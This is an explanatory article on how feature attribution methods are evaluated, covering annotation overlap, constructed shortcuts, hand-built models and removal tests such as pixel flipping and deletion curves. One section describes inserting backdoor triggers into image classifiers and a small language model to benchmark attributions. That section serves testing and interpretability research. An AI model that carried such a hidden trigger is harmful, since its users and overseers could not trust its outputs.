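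The score can change if the evaluator recomputes the attribution for a new model, but the change may not reflect how well the attribution method works. For example, the randomised classifier from the weight test had Shapley values of (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0), with 0.6/0.7, or about 86%, inside the outline. The method described both models correctly, and it scored 37.5% for one and 86% for the other only because the models rely on different inputs.

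Zhang and colleagues interpret two similar maps in opposite ways. When a map for "sink" focused on the faucet, they called it a failure and explained that faucets and sinks often appear together. When another classifier's map for "father" focused on the child in the picture, they inferred that the classifier ties "father" to the presence of a child. The sink classifier may well rely on faucets in the same way, since faucets help predict sinks if the two often appear together in the training photographs. The pointing game would count the sink map as a miss whether or not the classifier relies on the faucet. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) reports pointing-game scores for its own method but warns that they don't measure faithfulness, because an object detector may use regions outside the object's bounding box.

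### Radiologists' outlines on chest X-rays

In a large medical comparison, researchers used CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, and trained networks to recognise ten findings, including an enlarged heart, lung lesions, and support devices such as pacemakers and tubes. Two radiologists outlined the findings in a test set of 668 X-rays. Three other radiologists did the same independently and marked the most representative point of each finding, which gave a human score to compare with the attributions' scores.

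The researchers then computed heatmaps with seven attribution methods. They turned each heatmap into a region using Otsu's method, a standard algorithm that picks the threshold that best separates high from low values. They measured the IoU between these regions and the first two radiologists' outlines, and also scored the heatmaps with the pointing game.

Grad-CAM generally did best, but on average its IoU was 24% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its pointing-game score was 29% lower. For lung lesions, its IoU was 76% lower. Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on some findings, such as consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Its IoU for consolidation was more than twice theirs. The two groups of radiologists did not agree very closely with each other either. Their highest average IoU for any finding was 0.72, for an enlarged heart.

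The results for support devices are the hardest to interpret. The network had a 97% chance of ranking an X-ray that contained a device above one that didn't, yet the highest point of the heatmap fell on the device only about 36% of the time. Perhaps the network does use the device and the heatmap misses it, since many devices are thin tubes and Grad-CAM produced only a 14 by 14 grid, which the program stretched over an image about 2,000 pixels wide. Or perhaps the network recognises patients who have devices by something else in the picture. The researchers say they can't tell whether the model or the attribution method is at fault, and they advise against using such heatmaps to check which parts of an image a model uses.

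### Marked words and evidence passages

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support the right answer. The tasks include judging film reviews, checking claims against source texts, and deciding from a report of a medical trial whether a treatment worked.

The program compares an explanation with these passages in one of two ways. If the explanation is a set of selected passages, a selected passage counts as a match when its IoU with a marked one exceeds 0.5, counted in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads. The program computes F1 from these matches, as well as precision, recall and F1 over individual tokens. If the explanation gives every token a score, the program avoids choosing a single threshold by lowering it from the highest score to the lowest, recording precision and recall at each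 step, and reporting the area under the resulting curve.

DeYoung and colleagues treat these scores as measures of plausibility only. To measure faithfulness, they added removal tests. One of these, comprehensiveness, measures how far the model's probability for its answer falls when the highest-scoring tokens are removed. The table compares that fall with the area under the curve for a dataset of film reviews and for e-SNLI, a collection of annotated sentence pairs. Attention here means the weights the network assigns to tokens while processing the text.

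| Scores from | Film reviews: agreement with people | Film reviews: fall after removal | e-SNLI: agreement with people | e-SNLI: fall after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.395 | 0.105 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.416 | 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.513 | 0.437 |
| Random numbers | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.357 | 0.081 |

The three methods rank in opposite orders on the two measures for film reviews, but in the same order for e-SNLI. DeYoung and colleagues used classifiers built on the language model BERT for five of the datasets. The orders were opposite on three of these, and LIME came first on both measures on the other two. So agreement with people sometimes identifies the method that does best on removal, but it's impossible to tell when from the agreement scores alone. The near-zero correlation that Basu and Chakraborty found on e-SNLI supports the same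 conclusion, though it was across examples rather than methods.

Some agreement scores may also be artefacts. On the medical trial reports, attention scored 0.506 and random numbers scored 0.014, but removing the tokens with the most attention had practically no effect on the model. If attention were spread so evenly that every token had the same score, a program that draws the precision-recall curve as a straight line, from a precision of 1 at zero recall to 0.014 at full recall, would report an area of 0.507. Attention's score may therefore reflect how the program handles ties rather than agreement with the doctors who marked the evidence.

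*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) lists evaluations that rest on faulty reasoning, starting with the use of human annotations as ground truth. One example is the common practice of comparing attributions with word-level tags in SST-2, another collection of film reviews.

### Choices that move the score

The instructions given to annotators affect which attributions score well. In e-SNLI, annotators marked the words that showed whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For pairs where it does neither, they could only highlight words in the second sentence. An attribution that gives high scores to words in the first sentence would therefore lose precision on these pairs, even though a model has to compare both sentences to classify them correctly.

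Many annotators also stop once they have marked enough to justify the answer. If a review contains ten hostile sentences and the annotator marks three, an attribution that highlights the other seven will score badly even if the model used them. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected marks for all the supporting evidence in part or all of several test sets.

Expert marks are not always reliable either. *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection* cites an independent re-check of one collection of annotated retinal photographs. The reviewers increased the marked area of one type of lesion by about half and removed artefacts that annotators had labelled as bleeding. Even after these corrections, agreement between raters had an F1 of only 0.90. Corrections like these can considerably change the score of an unchanged attribution.

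Boxes take less work to draw than outlines, but a box around a dog also contains some lawn, and highlighting that lawn counts as correct. *Score-CAM* used boxes and acknowledged that outlines would be more accurate. It also noted that objects in the ImageNet validation pictures often fill most of the frame, in which case nearly any map would score well. To make the pointing game harder, Zhang and colleagues reported separate results for pictures in which the target covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other kind of object is present.

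In the tumour example, whether A beat B or only tied with it depended on the threshold. The choice of measure can matter just as much. One version of Zhang and colleagues' method subtracts the evidence shared with other categories, leaving mainly the most distinctive part of the object. With GoogLeNet, this version had the highest pointing-game score on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, at 85%. But when they used it with the same type of network to draw boxes around the main objects in ImageNet pictures, 57% of the boxes had an IoU below 0.5 with the annotated box. The plain version failed on only 39%, the lowest error in the comparison, because its maps covered more of the object.

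Evaluators must also decide how to handle wrong predictions. Zhang and colleagues gave each method the correct category and left the classifier's accuracy out of the score. The main results of the chest X-ray comparison covered only findings that were present and for which the program had produced a region. Both choices keep the classifier's errors from lowering the attribution method's score, but they leave out cases where an explanation would be especially useful. These cases are awkward to include because if a classifier labels a husky as a wolf, annotators can't outline a wolf in the image.

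Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*. They built a detector of AI-generated photographs in online reviews and computed attributions for 200 real photographs that AI tools had partly edited. The detector flagged only 75 of these photographs. When the researchers scored every map, the best attribution method had an average precision (the area under the precision–recall curve, computed over pixels) of 0.466. This fell to 0.200 when they gave a zero to each photograph that the detector had missed. They note that the second number describes the whole system rather than the map.

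### Maps made without the model

Scoring a control heatmap, made without using the model, helps show what an annotation score rewards. Zhang and colleagues included a control that always points at the centre of the picture. It scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC, because people tend to put the subject of a photograph in the middle. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output back through the network layer by layer, scored slightly lower with one of the networks, at 68.1%. The best method scored 78.7% with that network. On COCO, a collection of more crowded pictures, the control scored only 27.7%, against 43.0% for the best method with the same network.

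Kuturin and colleagues compared attribution methods with three controls: random noise, a blob in the centre and a map of the picture's edges. The marked region was the area that an editing tool had been asked to change, so the marks came from a tool rather than a person. In the pointing game, the edge map scored 65%, the blob scored 56%, and the best attribution method that returned a usable map for every photograph scored 60.5%. The blob's average precision was 0.462, almost equal to the best method's 0.466.

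They also removed the highest-scoring regions and measured the change in the detector's output. Neither the edge map nor the blob did reliably better than random noise on this test. One of their own methods, which traces the detector's output back to small patches of the image, beat noise on removal, but its average precision was 0.138, below noise's 0.170. Choosing a map by its overlap with the edited region would have favoured the blob, so the two kinds of score can favour very different maps. The removal results don't prove that the patch method is faithful, because they depend on how the removed regions were filled, and the researchers used only blurring.

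An object detector would be a more demanding control than a blob. Suppose a separate program, trained to find lesions, examines the tumour scan and returns (0, 1, 1, 0) without running the classifier. It scores a hit in the pointing game, a share inside of 100% and an IoU of 1, so it equals or beats A and B on every measure. It would get the same scores whichever classifier was applied to the scan. The second group of radiologists in the chest X-ray comparison were effectively this kind of control, since they knew a lot about X-rays but never consulted the network. On average, their outlines scored higher than those of every attribution method.

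If a control scores as well as the attributions, a high score doesn't require any information about the model. Beating a weak control proves much less. The best methods on COCO scored far higher than a control that chose the centre of the picture, but a good object detector would probably do so too.

### When agreement is worth measuring

Sometimes agreement with experts is what the user wants. The maps in the retinal study are meant to direct an ophthalmologist to a suspected lesion, so that the doctor can confirm or reject the finding without searching the whole image. Overlap with expert marks is a sensible test of whether a map does this, whatever else the model relied on. But overlap is only a proxy for usefulness. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) found that automatic scores for attribution maps correlated poorly with how well people and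 a model performed together. An evaluator should also say which goal the score serves. *Saliency-Bench*, a benchmark for heatmap methods, describes its aim as both highlighting regions that influence the prediction and aligning the model's rationale with human reasoning, two goals that no attribution could meet together for the tumour classifier.

Annotations can also reveal something about a model if the evaluator already knows which inputs it uses. In some *ERASER* systems, one part selects words from the text and a second part makes the prediction from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues consider such selections faithful by construction, so a low agreement score can't be due to a faulty attribution. One of these systems, trained without the human annotations, classified film reviews with an average F1 of 0.92 across classes, but its F1 for matching the annotated passages was 0.012.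 Its token-level F1 was 0.322, so it did select some of the same words. It seems to classify reviews well without the whole passages that people consider important.

High accuracy doesn't show which inputs an ordinary classifier uses, so an evaluator needs separate evidence of that. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on artificial pictures in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both relevant to the label. The network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. If they had scored an attribution against all the objects, they would have penalised it for correctly leaving out the central ones.

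Evidence that the model uses the marked inputs isn't enough either, because it may also use others. Removing both lesion patches lowers the tumour classifier's output from 0.8 to 0.5, so the classifier uses the lesion, but scoring A and B against the radiologist's outline still gives the wrong result. The evaluator must also check how the output changes when everything outside the outline is removed. For this scan, that has the same effect as removing the timestamp, which accounts for most of the output.

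## Building test cases in which the relevant inputs are known

Evaluators can construct the data, the model or both so that they know which inputs the model uses before they compute any attributions. Adebayo and colleagues did a simple version of this by adding hospital tags to X-rays. But a model won't necessarily use a tag that predicts the label perfectly, since it may do equally well from the bones. They therefore had to check afterwards whether each model used the tag.

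### Making a new feature indispensable

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) weaken the link between each input's original content and its label before they add anything new. For example, if scans are labelled "tumour" or "healthy", an evaluator keeps each label with probability r and flips it otherwise. If r = 0.9, even a perfect tumour detector will match the new labels only 90% of the time. If r = 0.2, a model that always gives the medically wrong answer will match them 80% of the time. In general, a model that uses only the original content has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), which is 50% when r = 0.5 because the labels are then random.

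The evaluator then adds a feature that depends on the new label, such as a timestamp on every scan now labelled "tumour". The evaluator trains a model on these scans and tests it on others prepared the same way. A model can beat the cap slightly by luck, but one that beats it clearly must be using the timestamp. With 200 test scans, a model that ignored the timestamp would reach 95% accuracy less than 1% of the time if the cap were 90%, and practically never if it were 50%. The evaluator discards models that don't beat the cap, because nobody knows which inputs they use.

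Finally, the evaluator computes attributions for the accepted model and measures the share of the total absolute attribution that falls where the new feature can appear. A low share counts against the attribution method. The evaluator doesn't need to know what a tumour looks like, so this test doesn't require a radiologist. Because the procedure involves training a new model, it can test an attribution method but can't directly check an explanation of a model already in use.

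### Why a missing mark counts as evidence

If every "tumour" scan has a timestamp in the corner, a model can classify a scan as "healthy" because the corner is empty. A faithful attribution for that scan should then highlight the empty corner.

Zhou and colleagues give the example of pictures with a watermark at the top for one label and at the bottom for the other. A model could check only the top edge and choose the second label whenever it finds no watermark there. For pictures with the second label, a correct attribution map would then score zero if an evaluator measured attribution only on the bottom watermark. Zhou and colleagues therefore measure the share of attribution that falls on all the regions the manipulations could have altered, including any left unaltered in a given picture.

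In their experiments, attribution methods were often better at detecting a watermark than at detecting its absence. They suggest that methods like LIME can easily hide a watermark by altering pixels but can hardly create one where it is missing. The tumour classifier is an extreme case. On a scan without a timestamp, x₁ already equals the replacement value, 0, so replacing it changes nothing. The timestamp's Shapley value is therefore 0, even though adding a timestamp would raise the score by 0.5.

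### Results on birds and beer reviews

For their image experiment, Zhou and colleagues used photographs of bird species that a network easily confused. They trained 100 networks with r = 0.5 and altered only the pictures with the positive label. The alteration was a blurred border, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of random pixels or a small text watermark. They evaluated attributions for the 70% of networks whose test accuracy was above 95%.

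Since the labels had nothing to do with the birds, nearly 100% of the attribution should have fallen on the region that the alteration could affect. None of the five attribution methods came consistently close. SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution on the region when the region covered 40% of the picture. Spreading the attribution evenly would have placed 40% there.

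As a network became more accurate during training, it must have relied more on the alteration, but only SHAP's maps of watermarked pictures clearly showed this. SHAP also detected watermarks better in larger type. Developers most need help with marks too faint to notice, and no method found those reliably.

In one text experiment, researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A network with an attention layer classified more than 97% of the reviews correctly, which it could only have done by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention. In another version, only the articles in the first half of each review predicted the label. Over 11 training runs, those articles received an average of 15.9% of the attention, with a standard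 deviation of 25.7 percentage points, so the result depended heavily on the random start of training.

The network processed each review in both directions before it computed attention, so information about an article may already have spread to neighbouring words. Attention to those neighbours could fairly reflect what the last layer uses, but it would still mislead anyone who took it as a score for the words themselves.

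Systems that select some words and classify from those alone did better. When all the articles predicted the label, most of these systems selected almost exactly the articles. When only half of the articles predicted it, the systems also selected some of the others, especially if they had been trained to select words by reinforcement learning. A reader would wrongly conclude that those words mattered too.

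### When 100% is the wrong target

Attribution B puts 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% of its total on the timestamp and attribution A puts 12.5% there, so the share ranks them correctly. But an evaluator who expected 100% would reject both A and B, and would prefer an attribution of (0.8, 0, 0, 0), which hides the classifier's use of the lesion. A model that beats the cap must use the new feature, but it may also use others. The original content is completely unrelated to the label only when r = 0.5.

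For higher values of r, Zhou and colleagues derive a range of acceptable shares from Shapley values. They treat the new feature N and the original content O as two players who share the credit for the model's accuracy. If a(·) is the accuracy with only the listed information available, the credit for N is

½ · [a(N) − a(nothing) + a(N and O) − a(O)].

For a perfect classifier with two equally common labels, a(nothing) is 0.5, a(N) and a(N and O) are both 1, and a(O) is at most r. The credit for N is then at least ½ · (1.5 − r). Since the total credit is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, N's share is at least 1.5 − r. This lower bound is 100% at r = 0.5 and 60% at r = 0.9.

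They trained 120 more networks with r between 0.5 and 1 and found many maps outside this range. The share SHAP assigned to the watermark fell as r rose, as expected, but the share it assigned to the other alterations didn't. However, the range describes a model's accuracy over a whole dataset, while an attribution like B divides up the output for one scan, so a map just outside the range isn't necessarily wrong.

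### Comparing two models

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compare models so that they don't need an exact target. Their benchmark, BAM, contains 100,000 pictures, each showing one of ten objects, such as a dog or a backpack, in one of ten scenes, such as a bedroom or a bamboo forest. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so neither label helps to predict the other. Yang and Kim trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

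Removing the objects lowered the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the level of guessing, and slightly raised the scene network's, from 94.0% to 95.5%. A good attribution method should therefore give the object's pixels higher scores for the object network than for the scene network. Grad-CAM showed the largest difference among the methods that score individual pixels, slightly smaller than that of the concept-based method TCAV. Guided Backpropagation produced similar maps for both networks.

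Yang and Kim also measured how often the scene network's map gives a pasted object a lower score than the scenery it covers. In another test, they added a dog-like patch optimised to leave the output almost unchanged, and checked whether the scores in that area stayed roughly the same. Plain gradients did well on both tests but poorly on the comparison between networks, so the best method depends on the measure. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and plain gradients scored the area much higher with the patch than without it in over 80% of pictures. Some of these higher scores may be correct. A patch can leave the output unchanged if some of its pixels raise the output and others lower it by the same amount, and Yang and Kim counted only positive scores.

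### Disputes about the right answer

Yang and Kim also trained ten scene networks, adding a dog to the pictures of one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. They expected the dog to matter more when fewer classes contained it. Zhou and colleagues object that even if dogs appear only in bamboo forests, the bamboo predicts the class just as well, so the network could use the bamboo instead of the dog.

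Yang and Kim tested whether the networks relied on the dog by removing it from the pictures. Accuracy on bamboo forests fell from 97% to 78% for the network trained with dogs only in those scenes, and from 95% to 93% for the one trained with a dog in every picture. Zhou and colleagues respond that such altered pictures differ from the training data, which could itself cause errors. But pictures without dogs were least familiar to the second network, and its accuracy fell by only two percentage points. The first network therefore probably relied on the dog, although the design alone didn't guarantee it.

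Zhou and colleagues have a stronger case against the benchmark in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020). *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* pairs dogs and birds with backgrounds that match the class perfectly, and argues that a correct attribution should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it was highly accurate on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone and on both together, so an attribution that highlights the dog may be correct. An attribution that highlights everything except the dog doesn't show that the dog is irrelevant either, because the highlighted background still shows the dog's outline.

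### Setting the weights by hand

More recent benchmarks still make such assumptions. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds and treats the whole shape as the correct attribution, because the background can't predict the class. But a network could recognise a square by its corners alone. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang and colleagues conclude from examples like this that designing the data isn't enough, so they set the network's weights by hand.

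They include Zhou and colleagues' procedure in this criticism, which seems only partly fair. A network that beats the cap might use only part of a watermark, so requiring an attribution to cover all of it would penalise a faithful attribution. But Zhou and colleagues' main image score measures only how much of the attribution falls inside the region, so an attribution doesn't have to cover the whole region to score well.

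The network in *AttributionLab* identifies which colour covers the most pixels among several patches on a plain background. Its first layers detect exact colours, and later layers count the detected pixels. Every pixel in a patch changes a count by the same amount, so a correct attribution gives equal positive scores to pixels of the predicted colour and negative scores to pixels of competing colours. A method passes if its F1 score against this correct attribution is at least 0.5.

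Integrated Gradients passed when the replacement value was the true background colour, (20, 20, 20) on a scale of 0 to 255, and failed when it was pure black, (0, 0, 0). LIME's result depended on how the software divided the picture into patches. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

Zhang and colleagues also used the network to check an automated test that inserts pixels in order of their scores and records the output. They ranked several attribution methods by this test and by agreement with the known answer, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.42. It fell to 0.02 when they made the network respond erratically to colours it didn't recognise, as a trained network might.

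*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides a wider set of small hand-built models, each with one kind of behaviour, like the unit tests that programmers write for separate parts of a program. The table gives the mean squared error of five attribution methods on four of these models. In the second, some inputs cancel the effect of others. In the third, the output depends on whether an input is zero, just as a heart rate of zero would matter to a diagnosis. The fourth computes a logical AND.

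| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling inputs | Meaningful zero | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.000 | 0.355 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.000 | 0.064 |
| Input × gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 11.899 | 0.094 |

All five methods solve the weighted sum, so it is a poor test for choosing between them. Input × gradient fails on the meaningful zero because it multiplies each gradient by the input's value. Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP both approximate Shapley values, so the large gap between them on the second model probably comes from approximation error rather than from different definitions of importance.

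Knowing which inputs are relevant can also help find software bugs. DeepLIFT, a method that compares neurons' activations with those for a reference input, had an average error of 62.9 on a model in which some inputs had no effect on the prediction. Lee and colleagues traced this to a misplaced normalisation step in Captum, a popular software library. Correcting it reduced the error to 0.000. On an ordinary model, a user would have had no obvious reason to suspect the library.

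Even when the weights are set by hand, there is more than one way to divide credit between inputs that work together. Removing the tumour classifier's inputs one at a time gives (0.5, 0, 0, 0), whereas the Shapley values are those of attribution B. Lee and colleagues derive their correct scores by replacing inputs with reference values, and deriving them by another rule could change the measured errors for models whose inputs interact. The counting network avoids most of this difficulty because each pixel adds to a count independently. For the same reason, it can't be used to test how a method handles redundant evidence such as the two lesion patches.

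### Inserting a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden response trained into a model so that a certain trigger produces a chosen output. The trigger gives an evaluator a known relevant input, while the model otherwise works normally. For text, Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues, who insert shortcut words into the training data, verify that the model uses them, and check whether attributions rank them near the top.

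Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, do something similar with images. They add a trigger to some training pictures, change the labels of those pictures to a target class and retrain the network. On new pictures, the trigger switches the prediction to the target class in up to 100% of cases. They then compute an attribution for the target class and replace the highest-scoring pixels with the same pixels from the clean picture. If those pixels cover the trigger, the network's output should return to what it was for the clean picture. They require both that the output for the target class falls and that the output for the original class recovers, because a method could lower the target class's output by disturbing the network in some other way. They also measure the fraction of the trigger that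 the highest-scoring pixels cover.

The clean and altered pictures differ only in the trigger, so the trigger must have caused the difference between their outputs. But most attributions explain one output relative to the output for a black or blurred picture. The rest of the picture can contribute to that difference, so the trigger needn't receive 100% of the attribution here either.

Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears. In the version that responded most reliably, removing one word at a time assigned the whole score to the trigger, while Integrated Gradients assigned it only 4%. This test favours removing one word at a time, because a single word decides the response. If the input contained two trigger words and either was enough to produce the response, removing one at a time would have no effect. In the version that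 responded less reliably, no method assigned more than 8% to the trigger. Other words may have influenced that version's response, so the low scores aren't clear evidence against the methods.

A high score on an inserted mark can also be misleading. *Feature salience* (2026) compared networks trained to classify dogs and cats using pictures with a watermark that predicted the class, pictures with a watermark that didn't, or pictures with no watermark. Attributions for watermarked pictures highlighted the watermark in all three cases. Some of this highlighting may be correct even for the networks trained without watermarks, since they classified watermarked pictures less well than clean ones. But a developer couldn't have used these attributions to tell which network had learned the shortcut. A sensible control is to train a second model on data where the same mark appears at random, and check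 that its attributions give the mark much less weight.

### Inputs that help without predicting anything

Some inputs, called suppressor variables, improve a model's predictions even though they have no statistical association with the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a model can use a patient's age to correct the blood pressure reading.

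*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) uses a test case with two inputs. Let x₁ = z + n and x₂ = n, where z is the label and n is noise unrelated to it. The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers z exactly. If z = 1 and n = 3, the inputs are 4 and 3 and the output is 1. With a replacement value of 0, both Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the scores (4, −3). The second input receives a large score even though it contains no information about the label on its own.

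The second input influences the model's output but played no part in producing the label, so whether −3 is a mistake depends on whether the score should describe the model or the data. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) draws the same distinction. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) warns that people often read attributions as if every highlighted feature were related to the label. In a hiring model, a score for an applicant's sex might mean that the model discriminates, or that it is removing the effect of sex from another input.

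Haufe and colleagues propose that an attribution should highlight a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the label. They show that gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can all break this rule. Removal tests don't reveal the problem, since removing a suppressor makes the model less accurate and so appears to confirm its high score. Haufe and colleagues also point out that in a two-input example like this one, changing the noise in the real world would change both inputs and leave the output the same. An older patient would also have a higher normal reading, so an evaluator who edits only the age may be testing the model on an input that matches no real patient.

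Haufe and colleagues' rule can deny credit to inputs that a model uses. *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes that variables together can carry information that none of them carries alone. If the label is 1 exactly when two random bits differ, each bit by itself is unrelated to the label, so the rule would give neither bit credit, although the model needs both. A score for a suppressor is faithful if the aim is to learn what a model depends on. The rule is better suited to other purposes, such as a scientist's search for the causes of a disease.

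Suppressors also affect the constructed tests. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) suggests that a model may use the background of a picture to correct for its lighting. It cites a benchmark of simple shapes on which some attribution methods did worse than edge detectors that ignore the model. If the networks in that benchmark used the background this way, an attribution method that highlighted the background would be faithful to the model but would score worse for it.

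The same problem may occur in Zhou and colleagues' experiment with birds. To judge whether someone has dimmed the centre of a photograph, a network could compare it with the edges. The edges would then contribute to accuracy even though they don't predict the label alone, whereas Zhou and colleagues state that nothing outside the altered region can contribute to high accuracy. Part of the shortfall from 100% could therefore be attribution correctly given to the edges, at least for the changes in brightness and colour. A watermark is easier to recognise without its surroundings, so this problem probably affects the watermark results less.

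### From constructed cases to natural data

Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang and colleagues reason similarly that one failure refutes the claim that a method works for every model of a certain kind. But a developer usually cares about one model, and hand-built models can be difficult in unusual ways. On the task with cancelling inputs, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 for the hand-built network and 0.060 for a trained one. Lee and colleagues suspect that the trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so the gradient signal vanishes less often. They can't be sure, because the trained network only approximates the intended behaviour.

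A method's success on constructed data is harder to generalize to real data than its failure. Haufe and colleagues point out that constructed data can't cover every realistic situation. Inserted marks tend to be compact and easy to outline, whereas a natural shortcut may be a slight difference in exposure between two hospitals' scanners. With label reassignment, the right answer is clearest at r = 0.5, but at that setting learning about birds doesn't help the network predict the labels, so it hardly resembles a bird classifier. Raising r makes the network more realistic but the right answer less definite.

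Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before anyone interprets a real model. The developer of the tumour classifier would add a small mark to the same scans, train a new model of the same design that has to use the mark, and check whether the planned attribution method highlights it. If it doesn't, the developer has no reason to be reassured when a heatmap of the real classifier shows nothing suspicious in the corner. If it does, the method can find at least that kind of mark, but it may miss a fainter one, and people may still overlook a highlighted shortcut that they don't suspect.

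## Removing inputs and measuring the change in the model's output

Removal tests work directly on the model that a developer wants to explain, whereas a dry run tests an attribution method on a specially trained model. This is possible because an attribution can be used to predict how the model's output will change when inputs are removed. For example, Attribution A gives the timestamp 0.1 of the tumour classifier's 0.8, so the output should fall to about 0.7 without the timestamp. When an evaluator removes the timestamp and runs the classifier, the output is 0.3. The evaluator can tell that the prediction was badly wrong without a radiologist or a list of relevant inputs.

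Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) argue in *RISE* for removing inputs to test attributions, using the example of a classifier that may recognise a car partly by the road it is on. Removing the road shows whether the classifier uses it, but comparing the attribution with a box drawn around the car does not.

Some of these tests use only the order of the attribution scores, some use only the few highest scores, and others use the sizes of the scores. An attribution can rank the inputs correctly and still misstate how much each one matters, which a test that uses only the order would miss.

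### Pixel flipping

*Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) explains that pixel flipping takes its name from a test on small pictures of handwritten digits. Nearly every pixel in these pictures was black or white, so researchers could invert pixels one at a time and watch the classifier's output. Pixels in colour photographs have no obvious opposite. The classifiers that the paper examined also work from descriptions of whole patches, so a single pixel matters little to them.

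Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to photographs by altering regions instead of pixels. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the picture x into regions and rank them by their attribution scores, highest first.
2. Record the model's output f(x⁽⁰⁾) for the class it predicts from the intact picture.
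3. Replace the highest-ranked region with random pixel values and record the new output, f(x⁽¹⁾). Without restoring that region, do the same to the next one, and continue until L regions are gone.
4. Average the fall in the output over all the steps, including step 0:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k = 0, 1, …, L.

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". A good ranking places the inputs the model relies on near the top, so when inputs are removed in that order, the output falls quickly and the area is large. The evaluator then averages this area over many images.

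The tumour classifier has only four inputs, so we can remove all of them. The two lesion patches tie in attribution B, and the table breaks the tie by position.

| Inputs removed | Output, A's order (x₂, x₃, x₁, x₄) | Output, B's order (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.42 | 0.28 |

The AOPC is 0.8 minus the mean output, or 0.38 for A and 0.52 for B. A scores lower because removing its top-ranked input doesn't change the output. Removing the inputs in random order would give a mean output of 0.45 on average, so A's ranking is barely better than a random one.

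Samek and colleagues compared three attribution methods on 5,040 pictures from each of three collections. They removed the first 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels, about 16% of each picture, and repeated this ten times because the replacement pixels were random. Layer-wise relevance propagation had the largest area on all three collections. Some of the researchers had helped to develop that method, but they did not tune its existing settings for the test.

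A method based on the size of the gradient did much worse, and on one collection of scenes its ranking was worse than a random one. The network had been trained on a different collection, and Samek and colleagues suggest that its gradients were unreliable on unfamiliar pictures. Without the random ranking for comparison, the area would not have shown that this method was failing.

They always explained the class that the network predicted, so they didn't need the correct labels either. But the area depends on the network and the pictures as well as the attribution. It rose as they trained a network for longer, and it was larger for pictures of objects than for cluttered scenes, where evidence for the prediction is almost everywhere. An evaluator can therefore use the area to compare attributions for the same network and pictures, but a larger area for a different network doesn't mean that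 its attributions are more faithful.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues plot the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed. The deletion score is the area under this curve, and a lower score is better. Their program sets a fixed number of pixels to zero at each step, in order of importance, until the picture is black.

The insertion score works in the opposite direction. The program starts from a heavily blurred copy of the picture, restores the most important pixels first, and again measures the area under the curve. Here a higher score is better, because the model should recognise the object after seeing only a few important pixels.

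For the tumour classifier, insertion starts with no inputs. In A's order, the outputs are 0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.44. In B's order, they are 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.58. If insertion and deletion use the same replacement value, insertion produces the same altered inputs as removing the *lowest*-scoring inputs first, in reverse order. Insertion therefore checks whether the model can do without the inputs an attribution ranks low, while deletion checks whether it needs those ranked high.

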